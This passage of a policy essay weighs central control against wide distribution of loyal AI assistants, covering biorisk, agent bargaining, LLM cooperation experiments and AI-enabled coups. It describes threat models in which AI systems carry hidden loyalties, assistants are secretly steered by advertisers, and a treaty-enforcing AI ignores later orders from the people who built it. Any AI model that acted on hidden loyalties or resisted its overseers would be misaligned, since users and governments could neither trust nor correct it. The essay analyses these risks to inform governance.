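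The 2026 evidence therefore shows that defenders can gain a great deal when they have an AI first, but it doesn't settle which side gains more when both have the same one. After most cyberattacks, the victim can also restore its data and repair the weakness, so society can learn from the attacks and reduce *s* over time.

### Why biology may differ

A software company can write one fix and send it to every customer the same day. Protecting people from a new disease takes longer, because somebody has to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture it and give it to people one at a time. Meanwhile, the disease spreads without further help from whoever released it.

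Biology also has a safeguard that software mostly lacks, because an assistant can write a program by itself but can't produce a disease without physical materials. Zuckerberg expects these materials to be easier to control than information and wants governments to concentrate on them. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that not everyone owns a machine that does it. Even a loyal assistant couldn't supply its user with DNA that these companies refused to sell. Such controls restrict a physical step and leave people free to use AI for other things, but they fail if the ingredients are already widely available.

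Zuckerberg also observes that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, perhaps because there is little money in it. But money doesn't motivate the people in Bostrom's apocalyptic residual. Bostrom notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons and would probably have used them. If attacks have been rare more because they are difficult than because few people want to carry them out, their past rarity is weak evidence that they would stay rare in a world where assistants make them easier.

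Buterin's defences could help contain a disease even if someone did release it. He imagines an outbreak in 2042 that fades because buildings filter their air and 60% of people wear masks when a pocket device detects the virus, and stay at home if they test positive. Suppose each infected person would otherwise infect three others. If cleaner air halves that to 1.5, and the other precautions cut it by a further 40%, each case leads to only 0.9 new ones and the outbreak shrinks. The population's safety then depends on most people taking precautions, and on somebody installing the filters before the outbreak, rather than on everyone refraining from harm.

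### Harms that leave no second try

On biological risk, Zuckerberg writes that "we should adjust our strategy" if harmful examples begin to emerge. Casey Newton, in Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, objects that Zuckerberg's essay never explains how to handle "a harm we can't iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic or a catastrophic cyberattack. Newton discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, a competitor of Meta, but this has no bearing on whether his objection is sound.

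That claim is slightly too strong, because Zuckerberg proposes controls on materials and faster development of cures, both of which would begin before any disaster. He would also give the government early versions of new models so that it could secure critical systems. But he wants to minimise any delay to public releases, and he doesn't say how good the defences must be first. If they were inadequate, people would find out from the harm, and by then nobody could recall a model that users had downloaded.

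Failed attempts could give some warning. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, there is a 90% chance that the first ten all fail, which gives governments time to respond. If half succeed, the chance that the first three all fail is only one in eight. Somebody also has to notice the failures. Zuckerberg wants AI companies to help the police identify people who misuse their systems, but Meta would have nothing to report if someone planned a failed attempt in the private mode he promises.

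## Whether assistants can restore joint choices by bargaining

Most people who close off other people's options do it to get something they want, and many would accept something else instead, though no offer would satisfy someone who wants to start a pandemic. The ten crews would all have gained from a limit on fishing, and Anna and Ben from taking turns on the autobahn. They lacked only an agreement that would hold. If everyone has a tireless negotiator, agreements that used to take too much effort to reach may become easy. In the delegation games of Sourbut and colleagues, this would be high collective capability.

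### Coase's argument

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people who harm one another can often settle the matter by private bargaining. Suppose that ploughing his half of the meadow is worth 10 to Ben, and that keeping it unploughed is worth 15 to Anna. If Ben has the right to plough, Anna can pay him 12 not to, which leaves him 2 better off and her 3 better off than if he ploughed. If Anna has the right to stop him, he would have to offer her at least 15 for a permission worth only 10 to him, so his half stays unploughed in this case too. If keeping it unploughed were worth only 8 to Anna, Ben would plough whoever had the right. The law therefore affects who would have to pay, but the land is put to the use that the two of them value more.

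For this to work, Anna and Ben must know who has the right, because otherwise neither knows who should pay. ScheerPost's *Coase, Property Rights, and the AI Debate Everyone Is Having Backwards* (2026) quotes Coase on this point and argues, against both Zuckerberg and his critics, that the harms of AI call for defined rights rather than a regulator. Bargaining must also cost less than 5, the gain the deal creates. Finally, something must stop Ben from taking the 12 and ploughing anyway.

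Two neighbours can often reach an agreement by bargaining, but a factory whose smoke reaches ten thousand homes can't negotiate with each household. This is one of the usual reasons for regulating such pollution.

### A negotiator for everyone

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), Seb Krier argues that AI could remove most of the cost of bargaining. He leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. In one example, a child has asthma, so the family's assistant charges diesel trucks a fee to enter the street. Each truck's agent compares the fee with the cost of another route and chooses the cheaper option. If a neighbour in labour has to reach the hospital, all the assistants on the street drop their fees. Ten thousand residents could also form a coalition almost instantly and set a single price for a factory's smoke. Krier prefers such prices to a ban,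 which treats essential and frivolous trips alike.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), are more cautious. They expect agents to make some excellent market designs practical for the first time, such as matching schemes that require each participant to rank thousands of alternatives. But they warn that everyone may have good reason to adopt an agent and still end up with a poor result. Agents may withhold information to get a better price, and sellers may make their prices harder to compare. They consider the net effect on welfare an open question. The British research agency ARIA is more hopeful. In a thesis for one of its programmes, Obadia (2026) writes that AI is collapsing the costs of finding partners, negotiating and enforcing agreements.

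Who starts with which rights can change the outcome when people are poor, and easy bargaining doesn't settle that question. If Ben holds the right to the meadow and Anna has only 8 to spend, she can't pay him 12, so the meadow is lost. If Anna holds the right, she turns down his offer of 10 and the meadow survives. Krier accepts this point and calls the starting allocation a constitutional choice, which he leaves to existing law and democratic politics.

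People who hold out for more money are a harder problem. Krier suggests that homeowners facing a developer could form a voluntary club. Each would privately enter the lowest payment they would accept, and software would turn these figures into one offer. Krier argues that nobody would gain by inflating their figure, since everyone would get the same price, and that too high a figure might make the deal fail.

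If everyone must agree and everyone gets the same price, the most reluctant owner sets that price. Suppose the building is worth 1,000 to the developer, ninety-nine owners would accept 5 each, and one wants 12. The owners would settle for 507 in total, but paying 12 to all of them costs 1,200, so the developer gives up. Paying each owner his own minimum would avoid this but reward owners for exaggerating their minimums. Krier would also charge people who name inflated prices, and make anyone who blocks a project compensate those who lose as a result. Such rules might work, but an owner who plans to hold out has no reason to join a voluntary club that has them.

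Shahidi and colleagues recall that Disney avoided holdouts by buying the land for Walt Disney World anonymously. Assistants could make anonymous deals routine, but they would also make it easier for one person to pose as fifty residents who each want compensation. A bargaining club would therefore need proof that its members were real, separate people.

### Promises that people cannot make

An assistant could make its promises more believable than a person's by letting others read the program that will carry them out. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed this idea in 2004 and called it *program equilibrium*. In his model, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs before choosing on the player's behalf.

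In the earlier game with two loyal assistants, an assistant that pushed while the other held back earned its user 1 and left the other user with nothing. Both therefore pushed, and each user got 0.01 instead of the 0.99 they would have got if both had held back. Now suppose both users submit the same program: "If the other program is identical to this one, hold back; otherwise, push." The two copies hold back, and each user gets 0.99. If one user submits a different program, the other user's program pushes, and the user who switched gets at most 0.01. Neither user can gain by switching, so incentives now support the collective option of both holding back.

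This program is fragile, because a single extra space in one copy would make both assistants push. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a sturdier program that usually simulates the other program and copies its action, but occasionally holds back without running the simulation. This keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

Language models are much harder to read than either program, because they consist of billions of numbers from which nobody can yet work out what a model will do in every situation. The other side also needs proof that the program it inspected is the one that will run. Assistants might therefore do better to back their promises with something simpler, such as a deposit. Pushing gains a user only 0.01, so a deposit of 0.02 that he loses if his assistant pushes would remove the incentive, provided somebody can tell whether it pushed. The assistants also have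 to agree on terms. *CoopEval* (2026), a set of tests for cooperation between language models, has the agents propose contracts and vote on them, since finding a good contract may be the most important step.

Countries have no court above them to hold the deposit. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, American and Chinese AI systems design a new AI whose overriding purpose is to enforce a treaty, whatever orders it receives later. Each country would have to trust a system that its own experts might not be able to check. If the system worked, the two countries could not change the treaty, even if both came to regret it, unless they had provided for changes at the start.

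The same abilities make threats more credible. Suppose again that Anna and Ben each get 1 if the meadow survives and nothing otherwise. If Ben threatens to plough it unless Anna pays him 0.9, she can ignore him, because he wants the meadow to survive too. But if his assistant has bound itself to plough unless she pays, and can prove it, Anna does better to pay and keep 0.1. Her assistant could protect her by committing first never to pay. If both assistants commit before either hears from the other, Ben's assistant ploughs the meadow even though both users wanted it to survive.

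Program equilibrium can also support very unequal deals. In the pushing game, one user's program could offer to hold back one time in twenty if the other always holds back, and to push every time otherwise. If the other program accepts, the first user gets almost 1 on average and the second gets about 0.05. The second user still does better by accepting, because refusing would leave him with 0.01.

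### Paying for what everyone enjoys

So far each bargain has had only a few parties, or people with something of their own to sell. Suppose instead that a town of 100 people could clean its air with a filter that costs 100 and is worth 2 to each resident. The town asks every assistant what the filter is worth to its user, buys it if the answers add up to at least 100, and divides the cost in proportion to the answers. If all the assistants are honest, each user pays 1. If one answers 0, the total is still 198, so the town buys the filter and that user gets clean air without paying. Every loyal assistant therefore has good reason to understate its user's benefit.

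When everyone knows that the filter is worth 2 to each resident, the assistants can easily solve the problem with a contract under which each resident pays 1 and there is no filter unless all of them sign. A resident who refused would save 1 but lose a filter worth 2 to him. Bargaining is harder when residents value the filter differently and only each resident knows what it is worth to him. Suppose each resident is equally likely to value it at 4 or at nothing. The total value is still about 200, but those who don't care about the filter won't pay for it, and those who do can pretend they don't.

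A resident who wants the filter will admit it only if doing so raises his chance of getting it by enough to justify the payment. This condition can be met when there are two residents and the filter costs 2. They buy it if at least one says he wants it, and those who say so share the cost. A resident who admits he wants the filter raises his chance of getting it from one half to certainty. That increase is worth 2 to him, and he pays only 1.50 on average.

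With a hundred residents, one person's answer can raise the chance that the town buys the filter by at most about 8 percentage points, whatever rule the town uses. Nobody would then answer honestly if doing so meant paying more than 0.32 on average. About fifty people want the filter, so together they would contribute at most 16 towards a cost of 100. The town could buy the filter only when unusually many residents wanted it. The table shows the best that any scheme can achieve if residents are free to refuse and their payments cover the cost on average.

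| Residents (the filter costs 1 per resident) | Chance that the filter is worth its cost | Highest chance that they buy it when it is |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 52% |
| 100 | almost 100% | under 2% |

Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) proved in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* that, under very mild conditions, the chance that a group agrees to a worthwhile project falls to zero as the group grows. The theorem applies when everyone must agree to the project, each person alone knows what he would gain or lose by it, and these values are independent of one another. They also give an example in which everyone knows that the project is worthwhile and the chance still falls to zero. Assistants that made negotiation faster and easier wouldn't help, because people would still have reason to hide what the project is worth to them.

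### Ways around the theorem

AI could weaken some of the theorem's assumptions. One is that people's values are independent. Pesendorfer (*Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, 1998) points out that news about a pollutant often changes many people's opinions at once. A mediator who has heard everyone else's answers can then guess the last person's fairly well, which weakens that person's bargaining position. In his model, a large group can agree to a project whenever it is worthwhile. But the best scheme he finds pays people with high costs only if everyone reports high costs, and leaves the government with what he describes as a lottery. Assistants that pooled data about their users might find such patterns more easily, though users might not want them to.

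Another assumption is that values are private. An assistant may know what clean air is worth to its user, and residents could agree to buy the filter on the condition that every assistant proves it is reporting honestly. Those who wanted the filter would pay about 2 each for something worth 4 to them, and the rest would pay nothing. But a user who wanted the filter could still avoid paying by telling his assistant that he doesn't mind the smoke. To prevent this, assistants would have to infer what users want from their behaviour and report it to the town even when the users objected, and they would then no longer be loyal in the sense used here.

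Assistants could also bargain over many projects at once. Suppose the town has a hundred projects like the filter, and each resident is as likely to want any given project as not. Nearly everyone will want about fifty of them, which makes the whole package worth about 200 to each person. Almost everyone would agree to pay a flat fee of 100 for it, without having to reveal which projects they wanted. Negotiating such a package would be very tiring for people but not for their assistants. The package would still fail if a few residents wanted hardly any of the projects and could veto it.

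If the town can keep out people who don't pay, it doesn't need everyone's agreement to fund a park. For a park that costs 100 and is worth 4 to each of about fifty residents, the town can charge 3 at the gate and cover the cost. Assistants could make such small charges practical for many more things, but not for clean air, because they can't keep people who don't pay from breathing it.

The town could get around the remaining obstacle, the veto, by taxing everyone 1 and buying the filter. This would leave about fifty people 3 better off and the other fifty 1 worse off. It might not pass a vote, because about half of the residents would oppose it. But a government that can act on a majority, or adjust the tax in favour of those who lose, has a chance of buying the filter, while voluntary agreement would almost never do so.

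### Agents that share a resource

Experiments with language models test a different part of the argument, namely whether agents find and keep agreements within their reach. In *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024), five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. The fish they leave double each month, up to that limit, so each agent can take 10 tons a month indefinitely. The agents choose their catches in private, then see what everyone took and discuss it. Across this task and two similar ones about grazing and pollution, the best of fifteen models, GPT-4o, sustained the resource for twelve months in 53% of runs. Most models never sustained it that long. When four of the better models played without discussion, overuse rose by about 22%.

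Those models are now old, and many of them failed because they didn't foresee what their catches would do to the lake. Reminding agents what would happen if everyone took too much made the resource last four months longer on average. In a more direct test of incentives, Piatti and colleagues ran four GPT-4o agents together for three months, then added a newcomer told to maximise its own profit and ignore everyone else's welfare. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

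*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) lets five agents propose, vote on and enact rules for their fishery. When fish were plentiful, self-government raised the rate at which all five survived by 22.5 percentage points. When the lake could not support all five, it gave no such advantage. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out that every agent in the original lake had the same right to fish. This made it an easy case in one respect, because real bargaining often starts from unequal rights.

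More capable agents don't necessarily cooperate better. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had groups of seven agents play a fifteen-round game. Each agent received 20 tokens a round and could put some or all of them into a common pool, which grew by 60% and was shared equally. With all seven in one pool, an agent got back only about 0.23 of each token it contributed, although the group as a whole gained. Each round, agents could also choose to join a group whose members had another 20 tokens each to spend on rewarding or punishing one another. If everyone in that group cooperated fully, each would earn 52 tokens a round, compared with 40 if no one cooperated.

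| Model | Average contribution, out of 20 | Free riders (gave 5 or less) | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

The models trained to reason at length, o1-mini and o3-mini, contributed less than the two ordinary ones. But o3-mini contributed more when it reasoned more, so reasoning alone doesn't explain the difference. It also earned less, probably because it used more punishment, which cost the punisher 1 token and the target 3. The agents couldn't talk to one another, so the experiment didn't test bargaining. Nobody told them what to aim for, either. In a single round without punishment, o1-mini's free riding is what a loyal assistant would do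 for a user who cared only about his own tokens. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites more recent work in which capable models failed to cooperate even when they had nothing to lose by coordinating.

### Agents that trade

Agents have done better at buying and selling. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), built at Microsoft, simulates a market with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. Customers wanted particular dishes or services at a low price, plus extras such as outdoor seating, and their agents had to ask businesses what they offered. When the search tool gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the best possible result for customers. Results were worse with an ordinary search tool, but the leading models still did better than a shopper who knew every price but none of the extras.

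Extra options harmed customers in this market, although supporters of AI bargaining expect agents to benefit from having far more options than a person could consider. When the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, customers' gains fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most agents contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. They also tended to accept the first proposal they received, which gave a fast reply 10 to 30 times the advantage of a good offer. Bansal and colleagues suspect the harm comes from these agents' limits and the market's design, so better agents may not suffer from it.

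Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees each got a budget of $100 and told Claude what they would like to buy and sell. Their agents bargained without checking back with them and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. One employee got a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. Most participants were satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

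Anthropic also ran three copies of the market in which no goods changed hands. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's best model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. Users with the stronger agent got better terms. For the same item, Opus got about $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid about $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

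The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals just as fair, and of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. These were colleagues in a friendly market, and a company that negotiates professionally might press its advantage harder. Krier expects good agents to become so cheap that everyone can have one, just as billionaires today have the same phones as everyone else. Shahidi and colleagues point out that if an agent performs better with more computing power, people may pay more for one when more is at stake. Rich users could then have the largest advantage in the negotiations that matter most.

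Neither market tested whether agents can agree to pay for something shared, such as clean air. A buyer and seller can trade a bicycle without anyone else's consent, and more traders give both of them more choice. But when people have to pay jointly for something they all enjoy, each additional person makes agreement harder.

### Which agreements still need public authority

Bargaining is most likely to restore a collective option when the group is small and its members know who the others are and can see whether everyone keeps the deal. Ten fishing crews with assistants that count every catch could agree to stay within 16 units, commuters could take turns on the autobahn, and colleagues could trade meeting rooms. Assistants may reach many such agreements that people would never have found time to negotiate. But even the crews need outside help, because an eleventh crew has no reason to respect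 their limit unless somebody can keep it out.

Providing clean air for a million people, or a stable climate, will usually require taxes or binding rules. Some supporters of widely shared power agree. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* argues that the more people share power, the more they can gain by jointly funding things that most of them value. But to do this, they must be able to coordinate on a large scale. The paper expects them to do so through taxation, and it warns against highly fragmented government.

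Bargains can also harm people who have no part in them. Two sellers with excellent negotiators can form a cartel more easily, and all the present owners of a meadow can agree to plough it without asking anyone who will live there later. A public authority has to limit what such agreements may do. It also has to handle people who don't want to bargain at all, which is why Krier leaves violence and catastrophic weapons to the state. Krier also relies on the state's courts to enforce the bargains that assistants make.

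Governments have trouble making binding promises too. Krier discusses the economist Daron Acemoglu's point that a ruler who promises not to abuse his power tomorrow can always break the promise, because nobody above him can enforce it. Krier hopes that public records of every deal and automated audits of officials would give rulers more reason to keep their promises. These measures would help only where citizens could still act on what the audits revealed.

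## Central control compared with wide distribution

A government strong enough to hold ten fishing crews to a limit could also sell the whole catch for itself. Central control is the extreme case of this problem. We can compare it with wide distribution by asking who can close an option, who can stop them, and who can reopen it later.

Concentrating control protects things that any one person could destroy, but endangers things that survive as long as someone keeps them. If a hundred people own a meadow and each has a 1% chance of ploughing his part, the whole meadow has about a 37% chance of surviving. A single owner would have to be 63% likely to plough it to put it in equal danger. But if a country has a thousand meadows with separate owners, each 20% likely to plough, about 800 meadows survive and the country is practically certain to keep some. If one person owns all thousand, there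 is a 20% chance that none survives.

### What a single controller could keep open

The case for central control is clearest in races. A lone developer has no rivals, so in Armstrong and colleagues' model it would gain nothing by cutting safety. It could also wait for years if waiting was worthwhile, whereas Anna and Ben could wait only if both did. It could hold the fishing crews to their limit and refuse to help anyone who wanted to start a pandemic.

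Seth Herd, who earlier described how a contest between obedient AIs could end in disaster, is cautiously hopeful that a central controller of artificial superintelligence (ASI) would use its power well. In *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (2026), he argues that past rulers did most of their harm out of fear, greed or ignorance. Many risked death or torture if they lost power, they needed their subjects' labour and land, and their advisers had good reason to lie. One Soviet party chief promised Khrushchev that he would triple his region's meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production for years.

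A ruler with a loyal superintelligence and no rivals would be safe, could make everyone rich while giving up almost nothing, and could get the truth by asking for it. Herd expects that most people in this position would become kinder over decades. He also thinks a secure ruler would be unlikely to commit to one permanent plan, because he would lose the freedom to change his mind. Society's choices might then stay open, although only the ruler could make them. Herd puts the chance of good or very good results at 90–99%, and the chance of very bad ones at 1–10%.

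Herd is more worried about wide distribution. If most people had AI that could invent weapons and build better AI, somebody would have to prepare a defence against every new weapon in advance. He doubts this is possible, so he expects that a safe society would have to watch every computer and workshop. Whoever ran the surveillance would hold ultimate power, which would defeat the purpose of distributing AI. He allows that people might run it jointly, using encryption and publicly checked AI systems that answer questions about security and reveal nothing else. His argument is about later systems, and he thinks that spreading today's open models probably makes the world safer.

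### How far to trust the ruler

Herd wrote the post after a debate with a writer called cousin_it, who expects terrible results from rule by one person or a few. A commenter objected that Herd had only shown that rulers hurt people for profit or pleasure, which is what ordinary evil consists of. Herd answered that profit would no longer matter to someone whose AI could outproduce everybody else. That is a fair reply about land and rubber, but it is less convincing about admiration and obedience, which stay scarce however much AI produces. Herd himself lists a ruler's wish for them among the risks. He also concedes that leaders tend to gather flatterers and might tell their AI to flatter them too, which a loyal AI would do.

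A larger difficulty is that Herd can count a future as good even if it removes collective options. One of his "fairly good" futures is a world locked into traditional values in which everybody is happy. People there might live well, but they could not choose to live under other rules. His 90–99% is therefore an estimate of how satisfied people would be, and is little evidence of what they could still decide.

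The estimate also covers only one ruler. If power passed to a new person periodically and each had a 5% chance of being terrible, the chance of at least one terrible ruler among ten would be 40%. Herd thinks a small group would be safer than an individual, and by this arithmetic he is right if its members have to agree. In a group of five with the same individual odds, a majority would be terrible only about one time in 860. But if any one of the five can command the AI alone, the chance that at least one is terrible is 23%. Both figures assume that the members' characters are unrelated, which is optimistic if they all won their places through the same struggle for power.

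Herd calls his own guesses unreliable and would prefer a pause in AI development to either central control or wide distribution. He says that without the danger of AI that obeys nobody, he would be undecided between concentrating power and spreading it, so his preference for central control does not apply if every AI is loyal.

### Checks that needed people

Kulveit, Douglas and their co-authors, writing on gradual disempowerment, pointed out that rulers have so far depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check in several ways. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal only to him. Someone could hide a loyalty in AI systems that others rely on. Or a few people could have sole access to the AI systems that are best at hacking, strategy and weapons design.

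Loyal AI rules out secret loyalties, but it makes it easier for a commander to stage a coup, because machines that do exactly what their commander intends will not refuse to fire. Davidson and his co-authors propose, as one remedy, making AI in government and the armed forces refuse to help with a coup. Such an AI would put the law ahead of its user, so it would not be fully loyal.

Suppose each person a plot needs is 99% likely to go along with it, and a single refusal exposes it. A plot that needs a thousand people then succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts, while one that needs ten people succeeds about 90% of the time. Real plotters choose their accomplices carefully, so large plots succeed more often than this, but they still depend on many people's consent.

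A country could lose control of its government without a coup. In an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar described a possible United States that still holds elections, but where party officials use AI from large technology companies to choose candidates who suit those companies. Nobody has a job, and voters pick whoever offers the best handouts. A few oligarchs settle foreign policy and decide what the country invests in. The government can neglect its citizens because its revenue comes from AI, much as some autocracies get theirs from oil.

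Almost nobody wants this, and Hadshar accepts that as the best objection to her view. She answers that the change might come too fast for institutions to respond, that people might mistake it for ordinary corruption, and that many of those able to resist might be getting rich from it.

If AI were widely distributed, citizens with loyal assistants could more easily follow what their government was doing and organise against it. But assistants can't restore the bargaining power of a strike if nobody needs the strikers' work. Hadshar wants legislatures, courts and investigative journalists, as well as the executive, to have the best AI. These institutions have powers and responsibilities that a private citizen with an equally good assistant lacks.

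Central control would give plotters a single target and make a mistake harder to reverse. Nazi Germany fell because other countries defeated it, and the Soviet Union ended after many of the people meant to defend it were no longer willing to. A controller of the whole world would have no foreign enemies, and its machines would keep defending it.

### Whether a provider would let go

Wide distribution keeps power spread only as long as it lasts. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has campaigned for decentralised AI for decades, agrees with Zuckerberg's aim but not with his plan. He argues that if every agent runs on Meta's machines under Meta's licences, Meta is distributing access to power but keeping the power itself. In a reply quoted by Shimabukuro (2026), he calls this "home ownership in a company town".

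Karryl Kim Sagun Trajano and Brendan Luyt similarly argue, in an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, that Meta could make its users more capable while strengthening its own position. They recall that in 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidised access to Facebook in poor countries as a way to give everyone useful tools, but that Facebook benefited most.

Zuckerberg answers with his business case, that people won't adopt agents that act against them. This argument has some merit, because a provider has good reason not to betray customers who would notice and leave. Meta's WhatsApp encrypts messages so that the company can't read them, even though their contents would presumably help it sell advertising.

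Users may not notice if their AI serves them poorly, however. In Anthropic's trial market, people with a weaker bargaining agent thought their deals were just as fair as people with a stronger one did. A slight bias towards an advertiser would be at least as hard to detect. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Manifesto Runs Into Reality* warns that advertisers could pay a free assistant to steer its user. Zuckerberg doesn't explain how Meta will fund its free version. The company told investors to expect $130–145 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Jeremy Daly's *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, and its operating margin has fallen from 43% to 31%.

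The business case for loyalty is also weakest when a betrayal would matter most. If serving its customers loyally is worth 10 a year to a provider for the next twenty years, a betrayal that loses them all is profitable only if it brings in more than 200. Promoting a sponsored flight or hotel would not bring in that much, but influence over a government might. Meta's independent directors are supposed to approve the safety criteria for each new model, but Zuckerberg, whom they are meant to check, has great influence over who sits on the board because Meta is, as he acknowledges, a founder-controlled company.

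Mike Masnick, who favours decentralised AI, doubts that Meta's commitment to it will last. In Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), he observes that Zuckerberg became concerned about concentrated power at about the time Meta stopped holding the power that mattered most. While Meta dominated social media, it took legal action against outsiders who built on its platform. Masnick points to a 2016 appeals court ruling against a service that kept accessing Facebook for its users after Facebook had told it to stop. A personal agent does much the same thing, so if platforms are allowed to shut agents out, even a perfectly loyal one can be of little use.

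### Who gets the extra computing power

Two people with equally loyal agents may still have very unequal amounts of computing power. Meta promises a free version for billions of people and a "dynamic auction mechanism" for those who want to pay for more. Zuckerberg says the auction will give everyone the lowest possible price and direct capacity to whatever people collectively find most valuable. But an auction measures value by what people will pay, so a tenant fighting an eviction may be unable to outbid his landlord for an hour of computing, even if the tenant needs it far more.

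In the earlier model of a lawsuit, each side's chance of winning is its share of total spending, and two equal sides each spend 25. If the tenant can afford only 4, the landlord does best by spending 16 and wins 80% of the time. The difference in budgets gives the landlord the same advantage as a lawyer four times as effective would, even though both sides use the same AI model and pay the same price for it.

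An auction still has advantages over the alternatives. Equal shares would leave much of the capacity idle while people slept, and letting Meta choose which uses deserved more would give it a new kind of power over its users. A larger free allowance, or an equal budget of credits to spend in the auction, would keep most of the efficiency and reduce the effect of wealth. Courts could also limit how much computing power each side brings to a case, though they would struggle to check whether each side complied.

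The differences between countries are harder to reduce. Trajano and Luyt point out that Singapore ranks among the governments best prepared for AI, while some of its neighbours lack fast connections, digital skills and reliable electricity. A cheap assistant doesn't help someone who can't stay online, and it helps less if its developers trained it mainly on other languages. Singapore has developed models called SEA-LION for the region's languages and cultures.

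Some of the inequality is deliberate. Zuckerberg wants the United States to keep its export controls on AI chips and to get early access to new models for its security. Goertzel remarks that the essay's "everyone" therefore has exceptions. Power could be balanced among Americans while America holds far more of it than other countries, whose people can't vote American leaders out.

### Why obedient AI favours large organisations

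Power could also concentrate without any provider breaking a promise. In 2019 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued that AI loyal to its operator would greatly increase economies of scale. Companies stop growing partly because people are hard to coordinate. Employees have their own aims, hide their mistakes, compete for promotion and need managers to watch them. If all the workers were copies of an AI that served the chief executive, most of these problems would disappear.

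For example, suppose each worker adds 100 to a firm's profit, but every pair of workers costs the firm 1 in meetings, misunderstandings and rivalry. The tenth worker forms nine new pairs and so adds 91. The 101st forms 100 new pairs and adds nothing, so the firm stops growing at about 100 workers. If AI cuts the cost of each pair to 0.01, the firm keeps growing until it has about 10,000 workers.

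Dai concluded that a country that put its whole economy under a single AI, loyal to a leader or a small group, might outcompete countries that refused. Hadshar argues that AI also lets money turn into labour, and labour back into money, faster than before. Today, a billionaire who wants more work done has to find willing people with the right skills, whereas AI workers can be had in any number by paying for more computing power.

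But cheaper coordination could also help small firms. In 1937 Coase explained that companies exist because finding suppliers and negotiating with them is costly, so employing people is often easier. If assistants make bargaining between firms almost free, as Krier hopes, a thousand one-person businesses might do the work of one large company. Which effect is stronger depends on which costs fall further. However fast their assistants negotiate, separate businesses still have different owners with secrets to keep from one another, while copies that serve one owner do not. Dai's argument therefore seems stronger, at least in industries where size already helps. In others, local knowledge or personal service may matter more than coordination.

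### What could keep power spread

Competition between providers is the simplest protection. Zuckerberg says rivals copy most innovations within months, so a user whose assistant became disloyal could switch to another. That works if users can take their records and at least one provider remains loyal. But a handful of providers could also act together. *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom* (Yank-Jacobs, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI called for pacing AI development, but Zuckerberg did not. A small number of companies can more easily agree on a pause, and also on terms that benefit them at their users' expense.

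Open models give users an alternative if every provider turns against them. Meta released two on the day Zuckerberg published his essay. The smaller, Muse Glimmer, can run on a personal computer, where nobody can withdraw it. But it will fall behind newer models, and Zuckerberg calls even a two-month lead "incredibly valuable". A citizen with last year's model would still have a dependable assistant but might be outmatched by a company with this year's.

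Buterin would make companies share more of their technology than they choose to. In "Balance of power", he points to existing rules that spread technology, such as the European requirement for a common charging socket and bans on non-compete agreements. He suggests taxing products according to how proprietary they are, with no tax on companies that share their technology. He also supports letting people build products that connect to a dominant platform without its permission, which would protect the kind of service that Facebook took to court.

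Required sharing would weaken the advantages of size that Dai describes, because a large company could no longer keep its best methods to itself. But it would also spread dangerous abilities along with useful ones and shorten the lead that lets a careful developer take its time. The case is therefore stronger for sharing the software that connects agents to banks, shops and social networks than for sharing a new model that might help someone create a disease.

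### Partial control

AI companies already combine central control with wide distribution. In November 2026 Anthropic released one model under two names, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. OpenAI has also restricted access to a version of GPT-5.5 specialised in cybersecurity, according to an article on DebateUS.

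This staged approach has an advantage when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. Altman recalls that OpenAI was once nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model, and that the worry turned out to be misplaced. OpenAI lost little by waiting because it could still release the weights later, whereas it could not have taken back a dangerous model. Altman applies the same reasoning when he says OpenAI may have to trade some empowerment for more resilience. He promises to be open about when and why OpenAI's principles change, but he doesn't give users a way to contest the changes.

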